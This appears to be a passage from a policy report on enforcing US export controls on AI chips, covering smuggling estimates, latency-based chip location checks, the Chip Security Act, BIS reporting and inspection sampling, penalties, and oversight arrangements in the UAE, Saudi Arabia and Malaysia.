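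Most other evidence is in dollars. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. These can be converted into rough numbers of chips at $25,000 each for an H100 alone, or $50,000 for a newer chip and its share of the server:

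| Evidence | Value | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, including attempted exports | $160 million | 3,200 to 6,400 |
| Eight networks, minimum | $800 million | 16,000 to 32,000 |
| Financial Times, three months | $1 billion | 20,000 to 40,000 |
| March 2026 charges | $2.5 billion | 50,000 to 100,000 |

The rows may overlap, so adding them together could count some chips twice. Smugglers also charge more than the list price, which would make the true numbers lower. If the Financial Times's three months were typical, they would imply 80,000 to 160,000 chips a year, which fits the think tank's middle figure well. If the March 2026 charges are proven, a single scheme may have involved a large part of a typical year's total, and the 2024 estimate could be too low.

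Erich Grunewald, a researcher on AI chip policy, told Transformer that individual shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre. An inventory at the declared destination should easily reveal that 10,000 chips are missing, but a handful could pass as breakages.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is. GPS doesn't work well inside a windowless server hall, so the leading proposal uses the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

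Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, its distance from the server is at most:

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres

Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen could not answer a check from Kuala Lumpur in less than 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so the check can overestimate a chip's distance but not underestimate it. The signature stops another machine from answering in the chip's place, unless someone has extracted the key.

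The method works less well near a border. A reply to a server in Hanoi within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometres, and part of that circle is in China. Slow networks also make it less useful. Replies from an honest operator in a remote part of Malaysia might take 30 milliseconds because they travel by a roundabout route, and a delay that long would not rule out the chip being in Shenzhen. Servers in more places would help with both problems.

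A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. An operator in Shanghai has no reason to let a smuggled chip answer a server in Malaysia, so the check would show that the chip had stopped responding but not where it was. If only 780 of the Oslo operator's 800 chips answered, the other 20 might be broken, switched off or stolen, and the operator would need its repair records to show which. A location check therefore works best for testing an inventory. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a chip in Oslo that a Chinese company rents would still pass.

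Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. On 30 November 2026, it said that AI cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use the tool so that export officials can audit the chips' location and authenticity (The Korea Times, *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings*, 2026). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement covers only some of these companies. Nvidia says that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions it has sold, and that its staff will also visit customers' sites after delivery.

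According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, the software sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips on its own. The operator has to run it and share the results. An operator that wants to hide a loss will not share them, but an auditor with Nvidia's delivery list could ask the operator why there were no results for 2,000 of its chips. This check would require server makers to track which chips they sold to whom, because Nvidia usually doesn't sell directly to operators.

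### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some kind of tracking. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the government's costs at about $12 million up to 2031, excluding chipmakers' costs.

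On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to include the bill in the annual defence act. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, he was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law, but both houses still have to vote on the final package.

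The current draft is looser than the original. Eastland reports that Commerce would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods in the draft: site inspections, written statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves. These methods differ greatly in strength. Written statements are weak because a company willing to smuggle chips would also be willing to sign a false statement about them.

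Chipmakers opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the bill's on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", and warned that rushing them into law could undermine trust in American chips. Supporters reply that the technology exists. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to working prototypes on H100s and to Nvidia's statement that location-check software was feasible to develop. It also objects that trade associations want proof that the checks work worldwide before anyone has to deploy them.

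It is no longer credible to call chip tracking infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, who sponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia hasn't confirmed the conversation, but it now requires its own customers to use a tracking tool. Tracking is still partly untested, because Fleet Intelligence runs at operators that have agreed to install it, and the prototypes have not had to withstand a well-funded smuggler with months to study the chip on a workbench.

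Security is a more serious objection than feasibility. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that smugglers can easily fool some location methods. It also compares the plan to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that had built-in access for the American government and found almost no buyers. Some of the methods it criticises rely on what the chip reports about its own location, a real weakness that timed and signed replies were designed to avoid. The Clipper comparison fits a remote off-switch better than a location check, because an intruder who took over an off-switch could shut down a data centre, while one who took over a system that only measures replies could learn where chips are.

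Foreign buyers may not trust that distinction. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. An operator in the Gulf or Europe could have the same worry about compulsory American software on its servers. Chipmakers could reduce that worry by publishing the software for outside experts to examine and by letting operators use a company in their own country to host the timing servers. The dispute would then be about who runs those servers and who sees the results.

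## Reports, audits and inspections

An operator may keep a full inventory of its chips and a log of who used them that BIS never sees. Information reaches a regulator in four ways. The company files scheduled reports, whether or not anything has happened. It sends an incident notice when prompted by a particular event, such as a theft or a planned move. It keeps records and hands them over if an official asks. In an outside check, someone who doesn't work for the company examines the building, the chips or the books.

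An operator won't send a notice about a theft it took part in or doesn't know about. BIS usually asks for records only when it already suspects something. A scheduled report can expose a problem nobody suspected, but only if somebody compares it with another source. An outside check relies least on the operator's honesty, but it costs the most and covers only what the visitor looks at.

The withdrawn data centre programme used all four. The remote access rule asks for less, and mostly from suppliers:

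| | Withdrawn programme | Remote access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled report | Chips at each facility, twice a year | Certain shipments to five countries, monthly |
| Notice of an event | 60 days before moving chips between countries; within 30 days of theft, loss or tampering | Filing by anyone who relies on the recommender exemption |
| Records on request | Five years of records on every condition | Evidence of the operator's customer checks, held by the supplier |
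| Outside check | Yearly security assessment, plus BIS audits | BIS inspections only |

### Half-yearly chip accounts

BIS required approved companies to file a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" every 1 February and 1 August. Each account listed the types and numbers of chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries had bought, moved, passed to others and installed. The company also had to explain any chip failures, losses, damage, relocations or resales.

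An account like this works as a running balance. Suppose a site in Johor, in southern Malaysia, declares 10,000 H100s in February. By August it has received 2,000 more, scrapped 150 and sent 300 to a sister site in Penang:

10,000 + 2,000 − 150 − 300 = 11,550

If the operator reports 11,400 chips in August, BIS knows to ask about the missing 150. If it reports 11,550, the total is correct, but the 150 chips it reported as scrapped could still be running in Shenzhen. A false transfer is easier to spot than a false write-off, because the Penang account should show 300 chips arriving.

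The paragraph appears to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, the clause on installed chips leaves out every country outside the allied group, including Malaysia and most of the other places where BIS feared diversion. BIS almost certainly did not intend this, since the next clause covers total computing power in all unrestricted countries. But a company that wanted to report as little as possible could have cited the literal wording.

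BIS also used the two reporting dates to check whether American companies kept at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company could have fallen below half in March and corrected its ratio by installing enough chips in Virginia in July. Banks do something similar when they shrink their balance sheets just before a reporting date.

This was harder for companies with universal status because they had to give BIS 60 days' notice of transfers between countries. In that time BIS could require a licence for the transfer or add conditions for entering a new country, so the notice worked more like a request that BIS could refuse. The notice requirement didn't apply to moves within a country, so BIS would have learned of the 300 chips sent to Penang only from the next half-yearly account.

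Approved companies also had to tell BIS if they failed to meet any of the programme's requirements. BIS set no deadline for these reports and no minimum severity for the failures, so the rule, read literally, covered even a perimeter alarm that failed for one night.

Under the original October 2024 version, both the data centre and the companies that reexported chips to it had to report twice a year, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024). BIS could then have checked the data centre's account of a delivery against one from a company with different interests.

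### Who files the monthly reports

AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, unless the company receiving them or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security grants this exclusion "provided certain reporting requirements are met", but doesn't specify in its introduction to the rule who must meet them.

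Whoever ships or transfers the chips must file the monthly reports, although law firms have given clients different answers. The summary at the top of Katten's article wrongly says that American-headquartered recipients must report. The body of the same article and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) both say the exporter must, and Morrison Foerster name the exporter, reexporter or transferor. The duty's place in the EAR also fits this reading, because section 743.10 is in the same part as an older rule under which BIS makes exporters of high-performance computers report after shipment.

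If a Seattle cloud company orders servers from Taiwan for a new site in Johor, the Taiwanese seller has to report the sale. The cloud company has to report only if it transfers chips to someone else, for example by selling them to another American-owned operator in Malaysia.

Each report names the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any additional end users, according to the National Law Review article on remote access. The report also gives the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. It is due by the first business day of the following month, so a seller that shipped on Monday 30 November 2026 had until Tuesday 1 December. Under the older rule for high-performance computers, the seller would have had until the end of December.

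A missed report could be expensive. The exclusion depends on the reporting, so a seller that doesn't file may have made an export that needed a licence. For 2,000 B200s at $50,000 each, the maximum civil penalty would be $200 million, twice the transaction value. BIS is unlikely to seek that much for one late report, but exporters have good reason to file on time.

These reports give BIS a list of what arrived at American-owned sites in five countries. The "end user" on them is normally the operator, so they don't usually name the customers who rent the chips. They also don't show whether the chips are still there a year later. The Oslo operator is outside the five countries, so nobody files monthly reports about its chips.

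BIS receives information about customers when someone claims the exemption for recommender systems. Holland & Knight describes an online report, and Katten says the supplier must give the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks it carried out. For the video company that rents 900 H100s in Oslo, the report would show about 14.2 million TPP. Neither firm describes a duty to update the report if the company starts using the chips for something else.

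Katten also found a contradiction that could cause problems even for a company that files correctly. BIS's introduction says operators already serving recommender systems can continue for 90 days before they need a licence, which would make the exemption almost useless to them. Until BIS resolves this, the Oslo operator can't safely rely on its supplier's filing.

### Records that wait for a question

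Records take up none of a regulator's resources until it asks for them, and they reveal much less about customers than automatic reports do. Under the withdrawn programme, companies had to keep records on all the conditions for five years and produce them "pursuant to a request from BIS". Under the remote access rule, BIS can get some information about a Norwegian operator's customer checks from the operator's American supplier, which is much easier to compel than the operator.

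Good records also show how an operator reached its numbers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) argues that the rule is unclear on whether an operator must add together the chips of separate restricted customers, and advises companies to document their method. If the Oslo operator has two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each, it is over the threshold if their chips are added together and far below it if they are counted separately. A dated note explaining the choice wouldn't prevent a dispute with BIS, but it would help to show that the operator had considered the question.

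An operator can't hand over records it has no right to see. Katten recommend contracts that ban use by restricted companies and give the operator rights to audit, suspend and terminate. Such a clause would let the Oslo operator have an accountant examine the Irish reseller's customer list, instead of having to accept the reseller's word or end the contract. Katten also advise lenders to write export compliance into their loan terms, including the definition of default. A breach would then let the bank call in the loan, which could worry a heavily indebted neocloud more than a distant regulator does.

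A five-year record-keeping period can be too short. Bosch's illegal sales to Huawei began in September 2020, and the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the settlement in June 2026. A company that began similar sales at the same time, and that nobody had yet investigated, could have lawfully destroyed its earliest records in September 2025, nine months before the settlement announcement.

### The 2024 proposal for large training runs

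In September 2024 BIS proposed regular reports on computing inside the United States, where the remote access rule doesn't apply. American companies would have reported every quarter if they exceeded either of two thresholds, which Sheppard Mullin set out:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- a computing cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits a second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second for AI training, without sparsity.

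At the H100's full 16-bit speed, the cluster threshold comes to:

10^20 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

That is about 133 times the number of H100s needed to exceed the threshold in the remote access rule. With 8-bit numbers, about 50,500 chips are enough, so an operator would have needed to know which number format counted. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to be over the thresholds, few enough for officials to read every report properly.

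A developer could start and finish a reportable run between two quarterly reports, because a cluster at the threshold, running at 40% of its peak speed, performs 10^26 operations in 29 days. BIS partly dealt with this through follow-up questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. It could ask about activities planned for the next six months, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous.

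Under the proposal, a developer that rented its computing would have reported the training run, and the operator would have reported the cluster. BIS could then have noticed a very large cluster with no declared training run and asked what it was for. The missing declaration would not have proved a violation, because a cluster of 101,000 chips can also run a popular chatbot.

BIS based the proposal on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. BIS does not appear to have revived the proposal.

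### Energy reports in the European Union

Data centre operators in the European Union already report their energy use to a government database every year. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 covers data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Operators report how much electricity and water they use, how much of the energy is renewable, and how much waste heat they reuse. The first reports were due on 15 September 2024, and later ones are due each 15 May.

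The threshold for European energy reports happens to be close to the limit in the American remote access rule. It takes 758 H100s to exceed that limit, and they draw about 530 kilowatts. So a European data centre with enough H100s to need a licence for its Chinese customers is usually large enough to also need an energy report.

When the European Commission assessed the first round in 2025, only about a third of the data centres it expected to report had done so. That figure counts sites, so the share of electricity covered could be higher if the missing sites were mostly small. Member states are responsible for penalties and had until October 2025 to put the directive into national law, so many operators faced little risk of a penalty in the first year. Even so, the form was simple and covered numbers that operators already know from their bills, and a duty to report on customers would have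 met much more resistance.

The Commission publishes totals and keeps each site's figures confidential. This made the duty easier for operators to accept, but it also prevents journalists and researchers from checking a particular site, so officials have to find any errors themselves.

Energy figures could help regulators check an operator's account of its chips. The chips in a site with 10,000 H100s would use about 61 gigawatt-hours a year at full power. If the operator reports only 20 gigawatt-hours for the whole site, most of the chips are idle much of the time, or some of them aren't there. The export regulator can notice this without visiting if the energy regulator is allowed to share the figures.

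### Assessors the operator pays

Under the withdrawn programme, an outside assessor had to certify each year that the operator met the security standards. BIS accepted only firms that the FedRAMP office had recognised and that had already taken a cloud provider successfully through FedRAMP High certification. This would have prevented an operator from hiring a friendly local firm, but it could have created a queue, because few firms have that experience and the sites were spread around the world.

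The assessor's certificate covered security controls, which include keeping an inventory, so an assessor would have checked that the operator had one. BIS did not ask the assessor to confirm the half-yearly chip totals or the customer list.

Companies also choose and pay their own FedRAMP assessors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this kind of arrangement in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Under the normal system, factories hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Data centres have more technical staff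 and more valuable reputations than most of those factories, but the auditors they hire have the same incentive to please their client.

A rule still in force protects better against this. Before an exporter sells H200s or similar chips to China, an independent laboratory in the United States must test that they perform as stated. Pillsbury reports that the laboratory must meet conflict-of-interest requirements and that no company from a restricted country may control it. The laboratory can test a sample from each batch, and it chooses the sample itself, so an exporter can't set aside a few compliant chips for testing. The test covers only the chips' performance at the time of export.

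### How an inspector tests a report

Suppose the Johor operator declares 10,000 H100s and 100 of them, or 1%, are missing. An inspector doesn't have to look at all 10,000. Each chip picked at random has a 99% chance of being there, so after 300 picks:

chance of finding no gap: 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

chance of finding at least one: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

The size of the data centre hardly matters. If 1% of 100,000 chips are missing, about 300 checks still give a 95% chance of finding a gap. The number of missing chips matters a great deal:

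| Missing from 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 50 | 78% | about 580 |
| 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 758 | almost 100% | about 40 |

An inspector is very likely to discover that someone has taken enough chips to exceed the threshold in the remote access rule, but quite likely to miss the theft of ten chips by a technician.

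The calculation assumes that the picks are independent. H100s come in servers of eight, and a thief would probably take whole servers. An inspector who checks all eight chips in each of 38 servers makes 304 checks but has only about a 32% chance of finding a gap among the site's 1,250 servers. Checking one chip in each of 300 different servers requires more walking but restores the 95% chance.

Inspectors also have to choose the sample on the spot. If the operator knows the serial numbers a week in advance, it can borrow replacements or move chips from another site. Inspectors can stop the operator moving chips by visiting both sites on the same day, or by having each chip sign a random number, as described earlier. If the operator's software allows it, they can check all 10,000 chips by signature in a few minutes, and need physical samples only for chips that are switched off or run under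 a customer's control.

Auditors pick entries from the operator's list and look for the chips, but this can't reveal chips that the operator never declared. They therefore also pick chips from the racks and check that they are on the list. Both tests would miss undeclared chips in a locked hall, so auditors also need the suppliers' delivery records and permission to open any door.

A gap may be the result of a clerical error rather than diversion. If clerical errors affect 1% of an honest operator's entries, a sample of 300 will include about three. The inspector has to trace each one to a repair order, a corrected serial number or a missing chip, which may take longer than the sampling.

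The same method works on customer records. Suppose restricted customers exceeded the threshold on 15 days in a year and the operator altered its log to hide this. An inspector who compares the log with the customers' own invoices for 20 random days has a 57% chance of picking at least one of the 15. For a 95% chance, the inspector needs about 65 days. The inspector can do less work by having software search the whole log for odd patterns and checking invoices only for the days that look suspicious.

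### BIS's inspectors

BIS calls its overseas inspections end-use checks. In a pre-licence check, an official finds out whether a buyer is genuine before BIS approves a sale. In a post-shipment verification, the official confirms that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them as declared. The inspectors are mostly export control officers at American embassies, and special agents sometimes fly in to help.

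Host governments can delay or refuse these visits. Since October 2022, BIS has given them 60 days to allow a check. If they don't, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes suppliers more cautious and removes some licence exceptions. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, so an operator that has broken no rules can lose its suppliers because of its government's delay.

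BIS is small for this job. Congress gave it $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and $235 million for 2026, each less than the $252 million penalty that Applied Materials agreed to pay. In early 2025 it had fewer than 600 staff, including about a dozen export control officers abroad. It completed more than 1,500 end-use checks in the 2023 fiscal year, then a record, but these covered everything it controls, including aircraft parts and machine tools. Many checks involve a visit to an office or warehouse, which takes far less time than sampling 300 chips at a data centre.

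The shortage would be fairly cheap to fix for data centres alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 foreign data centres hold enough AI chips to matter and that a team of two needs three days at each:

400 × 2 × 3 = 2,400 working days a year

That would take 11 inspectors, each working 220 days a year. Hiring them would nearly double the number of officers BIS had abroad in early 2025 but add only a few per cent to its budget, even including travel, interpreters and technical equipment. Finding people who understand both servers and export law would be harder than paying for them.

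Inspecting only some sites saves money but weakens deterrence. If BIS inspects a random 5% of sites each year and detects missing chips 95% of the time, an operator that diverted 100 chips has about an 18% chance of being caught over four years. In the earlier example of a supplier facing a penalty of twice the value of its sale, cheating was profitable as long as that chance was below 25%. BIS can raise the chance by targeting suspicious sites, but it should keep some random visits, because otherwise operators that look respectable could expect not to be inspected.

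### Penalties

BIS can impose a civil penalty of about $374,000 for each violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It does not have to prove that the company meant to break the law. For each wilful violation, a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million and send individuals to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in goods covered by American export rules.

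Under the withdrawn programme, BIS could have revoked the approved status of an operator that broke the conditions and refused it chip allocations or export licences.

BIS has collected large sums in recent cases. In July 2025 the design software company Cadence agreed to pay $95 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security and to forfeit $45 million to the Justice Department. It admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly passed technology to blacklisted organisations that develop supercomputers for China's military. Applied Materials, besides paying, agreed to several audits of its export compliance and to annual certifications based on them, and the managers responsible for the shipments no longer work there. BIS can use such settlements to impose outside checks that its current rules don't require of everyone.

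Penalties come years after the violation. Applied Materials made its illegal shipments in 2021 and 2022 and settled in February 2026. AI chips lose much of their value in that time, and a model trained on them may already be obsolete or public. A small operator can also dissolve and leave nothing to collect. A threat to stop deliveries, by contrast, can take effect within weeks.

### What BIS could do with more reports

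If 200 operators with five sites each reported twice a year, BIS would receive 2,000 chip accounts a year, which a few analysts could read. A computer could do the arithmetic and compare each account with the suppliers' deliveries. BIS now collects monthly figures on some deliveries but nothing regular from operators, so it can't make that comparison. Malaysia's disclosure duty, covered in the next section, fills part of that gap for one country.

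Reports can be useful even if BIS can't verify most of them. A dishonest operator has to put a false number in writing, and lying to BIS is itself an offence. Prosecutors may be able to prove that a site never held the 10,000 chips it reported, even if they can't prove where the missing ones went. An employee who knows the true number can also report the specific false statement.

BIS could weaken its own enforcement cases by collecting reports without reading them. If the Oslo operator had declared its rentals to Chinese companies every six months since 2023 and BIS had never objected, the operator would have a strong answer to the claim that those rentals were illegal all along. A foreign spy who obtained the reports would also learn where the world's most valuable chips are and who owns them. In 2006, BIS had to restrict its staff's internet access and replace hundreds of computers after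 an intrusion traced to servers in China.

The figures also have to mean the same thing in every report. BIS would need to settle open questions, such as how to count a shared pool of chips, before it could compare operators. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that the Commerce Department is instead putting more emphasis on enforcement and having less contact with industry.

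## What host governments add

BIS can demand records from a cloud company in Seattle and take it to court if it refuses, but BIS has much less power over a Malaysian company in Johor. American inspectors need Malaysia's consent to enter its data centre, a fine is hard to collect from a company with no American assets, and Malaysian police don't make arrests under the EAR. BIS can stop the company's future supplies, but it depends on the host government (the government of the country where the data centre is) for almost everything else.

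### Who can enforce a promise

Suppose the Johor operator has secretly sent 100 H100s to Shenzhen, although Malaysia had assured Washington that it would prevent diversion. The United States could not sue Malaysia for failing. It could complain or refuse licences for chips going to Malaysia, but refusing licences would also punish operators that had done nothing wrong.

If the operator has made a commitment of its own, who can enforce it depends on where it appears. If it is a condition of a BIS licence, breaking it violates the EAR, and BIS can fine the operator or cut off its access to US exports. If it is in a contract with Microsoft, only Microsoft can enforce it. If the operator only announced it in a press release, probably nobody can enforce it.

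A Malaysian statute is the strongest enforcement tool inside Malaysia because it lets police search the server hall and a court imprison the manager, even if the company has made no commitments to anyone. But the Malaysian government decides whether to enforce the statute, which may not prohibit the same things as the American rule.

### The United Arab Emirates

BIS extended its chip licensing to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and other countries in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), BIS had seen Chinese companies use third countries to get restricted goods. The main Emirati buyer is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser.

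G42 made its own commitments first. It removed Huawei equipment from its operations before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a board seat in April 2024. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the agreement behind the deal as binding on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

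The two governments followed with a framework in May 2025, when they unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. In the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), they promised to strengthen customer checks and reserve the computing for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and "approved cloud service providers". According to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the White House said the UAE would also align its national security regulations more closely with American ones and pay for data centres in the US at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

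G42 is building the campus, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centres. This arrangement may matter more than the diplomatic promises, because BIS can punish an American operator at home without anyone's permission. BIS approved chips for American companies in the UAE first. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that G42 was still waiting for approval in October 2025 and argued that its security exceeded the licence conditions.

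In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Each company could buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. Even if each GB300 is counted as only one B300 chip, that is more than 150 times the computing power at which the remote access rule starts to apply. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests BIS and the companies were still discussing the details.

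G42 has given the fullest public description of the safeguards. It runs American chips inside what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, with access controls, staff screening, continuous logging and separation from other systems. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* describes the controls as "aligned with" the principles of NIST 800-53. The withdrawn data centre programme had a much stricter requirement of yearly outside certification. In AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 says that its framework has approval under BIS guidelines.

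G42 has also offered a "common operating picture", a system that would show American officials where its chips are and who is using them. It would use cryptography to track every token the chips process. If it works, officials could see much that the Oslo operator never has to show anyone, although a front company with a clean name would still look like an ordinary customer. Jacob Helberg, an American official, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build the system, and called it voluntary. After a meeting in late March, the State Department said only that G42 and its partners were "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The embassy now describes it as a pilot.

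### Buying without a licence

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a country group that includes many American allies. It kept the licence requirement for AI chips there but exempted a list of buyers, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors;
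- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

BIS also said that it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

The entry for G42 gives its name, the goods it may receive and the expiry date. It sets no limit on the number of chips and lists no duties to guard them, log their use or vet staff. The withdrawn programme had nineteen paragraphs of such conditions. BIS may have agreed similar ones with G42 privately, and any conditions in the 2025 licence presumably still apply to the chips G42 bought under it. But because G42 no longer needs a licence, BIS can no longer use one to set enforceable conditions for each purchase.

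Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and has 30 days to decide. Under the data centre programme, officials from the Defense and Energy Departments also had a say.

BIS notes that approval leaves in force the end-use controls in part 744 of the EAR, which include the remote access rule. If G42 rented more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies, the deal would still need a licence, as it would in Oslo. The November rule kept the licence requirement for Emirati companies that are not on the list, but A&O Shearman report that BIS will presume in favour of granting licences.

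| Arrangement | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 framework | Size of the campus, promise of customer checks, a joint working group | The detailed joint commitments |
| November 2025 approvals | Number of chips, existence of security and reporting requirements | The requirements |
| July 2026 exemption | Approved buyers, goods, G42's expiry date | Any security duties the buyers accepted in return |

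Saudi Arabia has less freedom than the UAE because BIS has not given Humain a licence-free status like G42's. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia in October 2026, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt takes roughly 500,000 chips, so 84 megawatts would take about 42,000, more than the 2025 approval allowed. BIS can therefore review Humain's conduct each time the company wants to expand.

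American negotiators barred Chinese equipment from the Saudi data centres, according to Al Majalla's article *Buying a brain*. The talks also covered where the chips would be, who could access them and which network they would join.

### Five more countries that need a licence

The November rule requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Exports to about 40 countries already needed such a licence, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS chose the five because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, and it can add others. Shipments already on their way on 19 November have 30 days to arrive.

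BIS will decide applications case by case. According to the National Law Review, it will consider how well the host country's export controls work and how closely its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement, as well as American security and foreign policy. An operator with perfect records could be refused a licence because the host country's customs service is weak. BIS has not explained how much weight each factor carries, so the operator can't calculate its chances or know what to ask of the host government.

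The Commerce Department has also threatened host governments directly. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond by restricting imports or adding companies to the Entity List. Import restrictions are the greater danger for a country that earns far more from exports to the United States than from data centres.

The exemption for companies headquartered in the United States makes practical sense because BIS can obtain records from an American parent and fine it, so it needs less help from the host government. But the location of a company's headquarters is a poor guide to its honesty, as the charges against Supermicro's sales manager suggest. American companies are also still subject to the remote access rule if they rent to Chinese customers.

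The exemption could change who runs data centres in these countries. A Malaysian operator that wants to avoid delays could stop buying chips and lease its halls to an American company that owns its own chips. The American company would then operate the data centre, and the Malaysian company, as its landlord, would have much less to report to the Malaysian government.

### Malaysia's permits and disclosures

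Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit to export American AI chips or send them through the country. They must also notify the authorities 30 days in advance. Malaysia issues the permits under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, its general export control law.

This law covers chips that leave Malaysia, whereas the American remote access rule covers chips that stay there and serve Chinese customers. The difference mattered when the Megaspeed affair reached Malaysia. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) quotes him as saying that if the unit had bought the chips for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". Six days later CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with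 US AI chip rules* reported that Malaysia was investigating the unit. Johari later referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister.

Johari also announced on 12 November that a new law would make data centres disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. The government wants to know who operates each site and which large cloud companies are behind it. Of 117 approved projects, 55 are running, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Operators will also pay for power they reserve but don't use, so a smuggler that books 100 megawatts to make an empty site look plausible would pay for all of it.

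Electricity use is weak evidence of how many chips are present, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out. At full power, 10,000 H100s draw 7 megawatts, and so do 7,000 B200s:

10,000 × 700 watts = 7,000 × 1,000 watts = 7 megawatts

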